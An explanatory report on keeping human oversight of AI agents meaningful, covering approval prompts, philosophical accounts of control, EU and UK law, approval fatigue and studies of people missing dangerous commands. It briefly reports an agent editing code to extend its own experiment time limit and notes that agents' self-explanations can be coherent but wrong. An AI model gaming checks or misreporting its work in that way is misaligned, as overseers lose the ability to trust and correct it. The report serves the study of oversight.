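# Keeping human oversight meaningful as AI assistants become more capable

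## What overseeing an AI assistant involves

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system and can correct, override or stop it. This report covers AI assistants, which are programs built on a large language model that answer requests and also act for a person through tools such as email, files, a browser or a code terminal. An agent is an assistant that plans and carries out several steps without an instruction for each one. With most assistants, the overseer is the person who typed the request.

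Chatbots that only wrote text needed less oversight. A wrong answer had no effect until somebody acted on it, so the reader served as a last check. An agent may have already changed a file or sent a message before anyone reads about it.

### From a goal to a series of actions

Suppose a joinery with nine employees uses an AI assistant that can read the firm's email, edit its shared files and pay invoices from its bank account. On the first of the month, the office manager types "sort out the supplier invoices". This gives the assistant a goal but leaves nearly everything else unspecified. The language model interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan: find the invoices in the inbox, match each to an order, update the price list and pay what is due. A second layer of software carries out the plan by calling tools that search the inbox, open a spreadsheet or submit a bank transfer. Each tool's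 output goes back to the model, which may revise the plan, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the assistant gets stuck.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), call the distance between what a user asked for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They argue that the user hands over discretion along with the work. A navigation app takes over route-finding and little else, whereas the joinery's assistant also has to decide what "sort out" means. The manager knows that it doesn't include an invoice she is disputing with the supplier, but she may never have written that down anywhere the assistant can read.

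Things can also go wrong between the plan and the action. Passi and Singh cite a 2024 incident in which the company Sakana AI was testing an agent meant to automate scientific research. The testers had set a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. Someone who saw only the finished result would not have known that the agent had tried to change the limit.

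### Before, during and after the work

A person can step in at three points. Before the work starts, the user can set limits and give guidance, which Passi and Singh call steering. Limits include which folders the assistant may open, how much it may spend and which actions need a person's approval. Guidance is everything the user explains about the task. The office manager might cap payments at €500 and tell the assistant not to pay the timber merchant until a credit note arrives.

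Steering an agent involves a trade-off in how detailed to make the instructions. Passi and Singh observed biologists who argued about how much method to include. When the instructions were sparse, the agent filled the gaps with its own assumptions. Full instructions took more effort to write and could supply so much of the solution that little was left to delegate.

While an assistant works, people usually oversee it through permission prompts, each asking a person to approve one action before the assistant takes it. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how several products handle this. The software company LangChain lets the person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Amazon's version can also hand the step back to a person who needs to change the details or add information. OpenAI's browser agent Operator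 asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

The overseer can also act without a prompt from the assistant, by pausing, redirecting or stopping it, or by taking over the task. Bengio and colleagues add that these controls must be outside the agent's reach, so that it cannot tamper with them. The European Union's AI Act requires a way to interrupt the system, such as a stop button, but only for uses that the law classes as high-risk.

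When the assistant finishes, the overseer has its output and a log of what it did. Checking only the output is quick but can mislead badly. In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the figures for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

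Review is most useful when someone can still undo the damage. Bengio and colleagues mention a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them as one unit. That would work well for edits to a spreadsheet, but less well for a payment that has already left the bank.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents use different terms for oversight. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, according to the handbook page *Human Agency and Oversight*. A human on the loop is limited to ongoing monitoring of what the system does, according to In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems*. A human in command supervises at a higher level and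 decides whether and when to use the system.

One arrangement can combine all three kinds of oversight. The office manager is in the loop for payments if the assistant must ask her before making each one. She is on the loop for file edits if the assistant makes them without asking but she can watch and interrupt. She is in command insofar as she decides whether the assistant should handle invoices at all. An outsider therefore learns rather little from being told that "there is a human in the loop." *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, says that many people who use the phrase never define which loop they mean.

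### Why the user is usually the overseer

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Its reasons were that the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and that the user could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. Passi and Singh quote this to illustrate the usual arrangement, which relies on the user to keep the agent safe.

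It is reasonable to ask the user to confirm an agent's actions, because only the user knows what they meant. A stranger reading a joinery's prompts, for example, would not know that one invoice is in dispute. A less flattering reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

The arrangement makes the office manager both the user of the assistant and its overseer. She uses it to save time, but checking its work takes back some of the time she saves. She may also be blamed for choices the developer made, such as the default settings and the text of the prompts. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb the responsibility for a failure they could hardly have prevented. They want developers, and the organisations that bring agents into the workplace, to share the job of oversight. In a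 large company an IT department might take on some of it, but a nine-person joinery has only the office manager to do it.

### How long the tasks are

The best-known measure of how much work one person now oversees is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. An agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours if METR's statistical model predicts that the agent will succeed half the time on tasks that take the expert two hours.

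METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended its tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main result, which is that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

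That figure needs care when applied to office work. It refers to human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so an overseer can receive a week's worth of work in a day or two. METR's established tests consist mostly of software, machine-learning and security tasks with clear success criteria, and METR warns that most jobs are messier. The human times in the new tests are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found the doubling time robust, but calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

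Judgment is a separate weakness of AI models. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The sharpest objection comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which examines data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the two companies. On real research work, at an 80% success rate, estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the task lengths at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. According to Faisal's summary, the companies' own figures were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

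Even if Naam is right, a person can't necessarily approve every step, because a short task can contain many steps. Passi and Singh describe a test that asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this trivia question, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. Newer systems may write less, but people also give them larger tasks.

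Suppose the joinery's assistant goes through 60 emails in a morning and takes four actions on each: it opens the message, looks up the order, updates a file and drafts a reply. If every action needs approval, the office manager gets 240 prompts. At 15 seconds each, they take an hour. If she spends a minute on each, long enough to open the document and compare it with the order, they take four hours, and the assistant saves her little or no time on the invoices.

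Bengio and colleagues conclude that approving each action becomes impossible as agents' chains of actions grow longer and more complex. They recommend having people make decisions at chosen points, alongside monitoring and reviewing actions in batches. Developers also worry about approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize prompts less as they answer more of them.

### Three actions and one kind of record

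Approving every step also gives every step the same weight, even though a mistake in some would do far more harm than in others. Early that morning, the assistant asks to search the inbox and list the invoices due this week. This is harmless because it changes nothing in the firm's files or bank account, and the manager can ask for another list if the first is incomplete.

Next the assistant asks to update the price list. It has misread a one-off quotation for oak as the supplier's new standard price, and it overwrites a column of the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet keeps its earlier versions, so the manager can restore the column in a minute, but she has to notice the mistake first. If the firm sends a customer an offer based on the wrong price before then, restoring the column won't withdraw the offer.

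Then the assistant asks to pay the timber merchant €8,400. The credit note has arrived, the amount is correct and the manager has lifted the €500 cap for this one payment. But the bank details come from a fraudster's email, which arrived an hour earlier and said the merchant had changed banks. By the time the real merchant asks for its money, somebody has emptied the account that received the payment, and the bank can't recover any of it.

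The manager approved all three requests. Bengio and colleagues describe agent platforms as having converged on a design in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person the relevant information and resumes only after an "explicit, recorded decision". The joinery's assistant did that. When it had asked to pay the same merchant a month earlier, the manager compared the account number with the one on file before approving the payment. This time she was on the phone to a customer and approved it without looking. Both log entries show her name, the time and the word "approved", so nobody reading them later can tell which request she had read.

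## What makes oversight meaningful

The assistant paused until the office manager approved the €8,400 payment. She could have refused, and the log recorded her decision. Laws and guidelines use the words "effective" and "meaningful" for oversight that requires more than these steps. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the two words as synonyms and sets out what a person needs in order to oversee a system effectively.

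### Four conditions on the overseer

"On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" assumes that people oversee AI systems mainly to reduce risk. It considers an overseer effective if she can reliably prevent harm, and argues that this requires causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who only watches lacks it, and so does anyone whose choices are "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. The office manager had causal power, because the money would have stayed in the account if she had refused.

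Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each available intervention would achieve. The knowledge needn't be perfect. To judge this payment, the manager needed to know that the account number had changed and that the new one came from an email.

A person has self-control if she can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Lack of sleep can have the same effect.

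An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving other people's interests due weight. Someone who meets the other three conditions could still be lazy or malicious. For instance, a racist who oversees a university's admissions software could override it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

At the joinery, epistemic access failed because the manager didn't know the account number had changed, although the old one was on file. It is less clear whether self-control failed too, since she could have asked the customer to hold for a minute. The definitions don't settle this because they use words like "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness because the control an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas a tool that ranks university applicants may only need an overseer who can disregard the ranking.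 They leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

They also point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so they offer the slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". So if it would be unfair to hold the overseer responsible for a failure, the oversight wasn't effective. But this gives an odd result for the manager. Strictly, she wasn't responsible for the payment because she lacked the knowledge, though most people would say she should have looked.

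### What an agent's user has to see

Passi and Singh's account, developed specifically for agents, has four components: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge is a realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation is seeing and interpreting what it does in a given case, including its intermediate steps. Control is the user's ability to limit its tools, data and actions. Intervention is pausing, correcting or reversing its work in time.

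Passi and Singh divide what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access into two parts, and an overseer can have either without the other. The manager might know that forged emails can fool assistants but be unable to see where these bank details came from. Or the prompt might show her the source, but she might not know that it matters. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three components, so a pause button doesn't help much if the overseer can't tell when to use it.

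A person can observe an AI's work without reading all of it. In one biology laboratory studied, a task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked a simple plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong. For a joinery, a similar check might be one line in the payment prompt: "This account number differs from the last one used."

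Such a cue helps only with the failures it reveals. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. Passi and Singh also warn against asking the agent to explain itself afterwards, because its explanation can be coherent but wrong.

Passi and Singh discuss overload at length and ask employers to provide time for the work, but their four components don't include the overseer's motives or state of mind. With a perfect prompt, good training and a working refuse button, the manager would have everything on the list that a developer could supply. She could still press "approve" while talking to a customer, and by Sterz and colleagues' account her oversight would then fall short on self-control or intentions.

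### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers came to the same problem through autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for example if their job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

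A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons, meaning that it would behave differently if those reasons, or the facts they depend on, were different. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs failed this condition. It gave the right answers, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

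Suppose the joinery's assistant holds back the disputed invoice. If it does so because the manager disputes the bill, it is acting on her reasons. If the file just wouldn't open, the result is the same this month, but next month the assistant may pay a disputed bill whose file opens normally. An overseer can't distinguish the two cases by checking results, so she has to vary the circumstances or look at the steps the assistant took.

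Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. The name comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand.

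This deals with the odd result about the manager. She didn't know about the new account number when she pressed "approve", but she knew payments needed checking, because she had checked the previous one. Her responsibility traces back to her choice to approve without looking. Some of it may go back further, to the assistant's developers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult.

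Tracing can fail even if everybody is competent and well-meaning. The assistant's developers may know that a forged email can fool it, but consider payments the customer's responsibility. The manager may accept that payments are her responsibility, but believe that the assistant verifies bank details. Tracing requires someone who both understands the assistant's limits and accepts responsibility for what it does, and here nobody does both. The paper describes the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

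An arrangement can meet these conditions but fail the four conditions on the overseer. Suppose the owner of the joinery wants to hold on to cash, so he tells the assistant to pay small suppliers weeks after the legal deadline, and it does. The assistant responds to his reasons, and he understands what it does and that people will blame him for it, so he is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence, and say the same of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. But the owner doesn't have fitting intentions, so Sterz and colleagues wouldn't call his oversight effective.

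The accounts of oversight also give different results in a more benign case. Suppose the assistant can pay only into bank accounts that the manager has entered herself after phoning the supplier, and nobody approves individual payments. The software would have rejected the fraudster's account. As far as forged bank details go, the arrangement tracks the manager's reasons and traces back to her understanding, but no overseer has epistemic access to any particular payment before it leaves the bank.

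### Oversight, control and the need to document both

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would call that list of accounts control rather than oversight. For them, control operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or takes place afterwards, and it mostly detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. By these definitions, approving each payment is control and reading the log on Friday is oversight. Sterz and colleagues, like the AI Act, call both oversight.

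The boundary between control and oversight is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and steps in. They concede that a factory line with a quality inspector could count either as one system with a person in the loop or as an automated line with an overseer. The distinction is still useful because control fails if harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react, while review after the fact fails if nobody can detect the mistake or nobody can reverse it.

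Manheim and Homewood put the burden of proof on the organisation that claims people supervise a system. It should document which risks the oversight addresses, what the person does, what has to be true for the oversight to work, and how it can fail. They argue that unless this documentation is public or open to outside review, nobody can distinguish the claim from "safety-washing", a show of safety that gives false assurance. The table shows their form filled in for the joinery's payment prompts, as an illustration.

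| Field | Entry for the payment prompts |
|---|---|
| Method | The assistant asks the office manager before each payment |
| Time and type | During the work; human control |
| Risks addressed | Wrong amounts, disputed invoices, forged bank details |
| Human involvement | She compares the amount and account number with the firm's records |
| Conditions for it to work | The prompt shows the old and new account numbers; she has an uninterrupted minute |
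| Ways it can fail | She approves without reading; the firm's own records are wrong |
| Review | Every three months, and whenever the assistant gains a new tool |

Writing down the conditions would have shown, before any fraud took place, that nobody at the joinery had arranged for the manager to have an uninterrupted minute. The review matters because a change in how a system is used can make the oversight ineffective. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take the wheel. The plan fails when a family uses the car to transport children.

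Multiplying coverage, detection and remediation gives a rough estimate of the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the overseer stops. To use invented figures, suppose a manager gets a prompt for every payment, recognises six in ten of the bad ones, and can always stop those she recognises. Her catch rate for payments is 1 × 0.6 × 1, or 60%. If she looks at half of all file edits, spots eight in ten of the mistakes in those, and reverses nine in ten of the mistakes she spots in time, her catch rate for edits is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. Detection is the hardest of the three to measure, and a firm would need to run an experiment to do it.

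### The case against relying on a person

Ben Green, who studies the regulation of algorithms, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and doubts that requiring human oversight does much good. According to Sterz and colleagues, he argues that people often fail to catch a system's errors and sometimes override correct outputs. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed system look legitimate. For example, an office that would never let a faulty tool decide alone may adopt it because an employee signs off on each decision. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

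Organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to outperform their staff, and then appoint the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Passi and Singh apply Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to the users of agents. The term adds a complaint about fairness, because an operator with responsibility but little power shields the technology and the company behind it from blame, just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers in a collision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control in this way.

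Blaming people who have no power over an outcome may not even make them feel responsible for it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt that they knew less about the situation and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on human oversight is mixed rather than hopeless. In several studies, operators caught errors by automated systems, and practice with faulty outputs can make people better at spotting them. Design can help too. In one method, the software produces a set of answers that very likely includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the software proceeds with it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made decisions more accurate on some tasks.

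What critics expect the overseer to achieve also matters. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where person and system together do better than either would alone. Some of the sceptics' evidence concerns synergy, but the office manager has to notice a changed account number, which doesn't require her to be better than the assistant at processing invoices. Gaube and colleagues would also have other people monitor the system's performance over many tasks and enforce rules and contracts, so not everything would depend on her.

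These replies show that oversight can work under some conditions, but they don't justify rules that require a human overseer without checking whether those conditions hold. Such rules were Green's main target. On this point, his demand for evidence and Manheim and Homewood's demand for documentation lead to much the same policy. Sterz and colleagues' account also helps address Elish's complaint. If an overseer lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a harm, she wasn't morally responsible for it, and whoever set up the arrangement can't claim the oversight was effective.

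### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The system must come in a form that enables its overseers to:

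- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor how it operates
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

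This list covers most of what Sterz and colleagues ask for, apart from intentions, which the law hardly addresses. They criticise it as uneven because it is specific about a stop button but vague about what understanding a system's limits involves, and it doesn't mention understanding the system's inputs. The article names only one of many psychological biases and doesn't define "effectively". It requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

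Technical standards should eventually fill in some of this detail. The German standards body DIN lists a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open for comment until 7 October 2026. By that month only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. The European Commission promises separate guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), but only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

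Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

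An assistant that only pays invoices probably falls outside these rules. If the joinery also used it to sift job applications, that use would be high-risk, even if the manager made the final choice herself. According to the Commission's draft, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, protects people, with exceptions, from decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Involving a human decision-maker can take a case outside the rule, which gives a firm a reason to add one. The article doesn't specify how much that person has to do, but European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture isn't enough.

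Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it. Older, more concrete guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says reviewers should take an active part, weigh the system's recommendation along with other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

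Suppose the assistant ranks 60 job applicants and the manager, who has the authority to disagree with any ranking, rejects the bottom 50 in two minutes. Her involvement looks too slight to count as meaningful under the regulator's guidance, but neither Article 22 nor the UK Act sets a minimum time per application or a minimum number she must read.

### Time, training, authority and freedom to refuse

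Whether an overseer can meet any of these tests depends a good deal on her employer. Article 26(2) doesn't mention time, but Sterz and colleagues describe how a lack of it undermines oversight. A person with only a few seconds to respond can't find out enough, and if the chance to override passes in a split second, she has no real power either. Passi and Singh want organisations to schedule time and staff for oversight instead of adding it to a full workload. If checking payments takes an hour a day at the joinery, the manager needs an hour less of other work.

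Training has to cover how the system fails. The manager would learn more from checking ten invoices, two of them forged, than from a tour of the assistant's menus. Passi and Singh also want firms to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, order it to repeat a task or challenge its output. At the joinery, this means deciding whether the manager can cut off the assistant's access to the bank account without asking the owner.

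She also needs to be able to refuse without making trouble for herself. Sterz and colleagues note that holding overseers accountable for their decisions can make them more attentive, but it can also backfire. If they have to file a report each time they override the system, they may let through an output they believe is wrong. An employer can create this pressure without intending to. If the owner asks about every late payment and never about an approved one, the manager will learn that approving causes her less trouble. One remedy would be to ask her for a short reason whether she approves or refuses.

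The office manager's two roles also conflict, since she has to get the bills paid and stop payments that look wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a personnel manager has to invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager can't do both jobs well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes overseers more likely to want to do the job properly. Badly designed work can make them less likely to, and according to Sterz and colleagues, some people override a system's outputs just to feel needed.

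## Why people approve dangerous requests

The office manager at the joinery knew how to check a supplier's account number because she had done it for the same merchant a month earlier. The second prompt was no harder to read than the first. But suppose she had answered 2,000 harmless prompts in between.

A person who uses an AI assistant to process invoices reads every approval prompt in her first days with it. Nearly all the prompts are requests to search the inbox or change a cell in a spreadsheet, so reading them rarely reveals a problem. Reading also delays the invoices, while clicking "approve" lets the assistant continue at once.

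After a few weeks, the manager recognises the approval box and the button before she has read the words, and she clicks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking dominates when decisions are routine, and people don't easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. A fraudulent payment request appears in the same box as every other request, so nothing prompts her to switch.

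When a user approves a payment she should have refused, it still feels like success. The assistant reports that it has paid the merchant and moves on to the next invoice, just as it would after a legitimate payment. She may not learn of the mistake for weeks, and in the meantime her habit of approving requests gets stronger.

The AI company Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of approving requests without paying close attention to them, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The name is slightly misleading, because people can form the habit without being tired. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked.

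### Reliable machines and rare targets

Long before AI assistants existed, psychologists described much of this in people who monitor automated equipment. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition of complacency, in which someone monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and misses or mishandles failures as a result. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable, and it affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment, people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but they still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

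A related problem, studied in research on vigilance, is that people get worse at spotting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that operators of very reliable systems, such as those that fail once in 10 million hours of use, tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. The office manager answers short prompts between other jobs rather than watching a screen for hours, so complacency probably describes her better than a decline in vigilance.

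The closest laboratory parallel to her task is visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People can miss even rarer targets much more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of trials from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

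Researchers usually explain this with signal detection theory. The theory distinguishes between how well a searcher can tell targets from harmless objects and how much evidence they want before they report a target, which is called their "criterion". When targets become rare, people want more evidence. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how searchers then find fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms, look at fewer objects in each image, and decide sooner that nothing is there. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and it has proved hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

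*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in most vigilance experiments the signal soon vanishes, whereas a screener's image stays until the screener moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so the manager could have taken as long as she liked. But her position is worse than a screener's in one way, because searching is the screener's whole job and she is trying to get the bills paid. The experiments used pictures, and judging a prompt may require knowledge that isn't on the screen, so the percentages don't carry over to prompts, though the direction of the effect probably does.

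### One dangerous prompt among many

The most direct evidence about permission prompts is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

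The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic tested the same commands on "auto mode", which uses a classifier to block risky actions. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well regardless of session length.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
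| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the figures 800 and 6, and the other two follow by subtraction. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone.

With so many testers, chance could plausibly have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger source of doubt. The code didn't belong to the testers, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and some may have assumed, correctly, that they couldn't do any damage. That would make them less careful than developers at work. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike a fraudster's account number. Both should have raised the catch rate. We can't tell from the study how much these effects offset each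 other, so 13.6% isn't an estimate of what developers catch in their own projects. The study does show that most people can approve an obviously dangerous command even when they can see it and have a working refuse button.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over a session. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

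Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Prompts nobody reads and prompts nobody can judge

Developers' own accounts suggest that the problem isn't confined to paid testers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was similar, at 61%. The researchers suggest that reviewing code and approving actions are separate checks, and that someone can be careful about only one of them.

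Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve freely may simply run into more problems, so the gap doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

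Some users stop answering approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that automatic approval played a part in 80. It attributes the use of automatic approval to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have to answer.

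In 31 of the 290 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. Even a fully attentive person could mistakenly approve it, because they lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

Adding the missing information may not be enough to stop people from approving dangerous requests. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The threat players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. The log just above the prompt showed the script, including a line that sent data to an outside server, yet players approved the command 64.7% of the time.

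### Checking the wrong thing

Overseers can also try hard and still miss a fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. Two of the six programs were correct, and two visibly failed a set of automatic tests. The other two had silent defects, meaning they passed the tests but violated a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned everyone that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

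Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They fixed 75% of those in a billing task but only 8% in a task called Conflicts. The billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's running total. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

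In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required tests. But in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 cases people tested for a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. Five times they looked at that evidence but didn't see what it meant. Another four times they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

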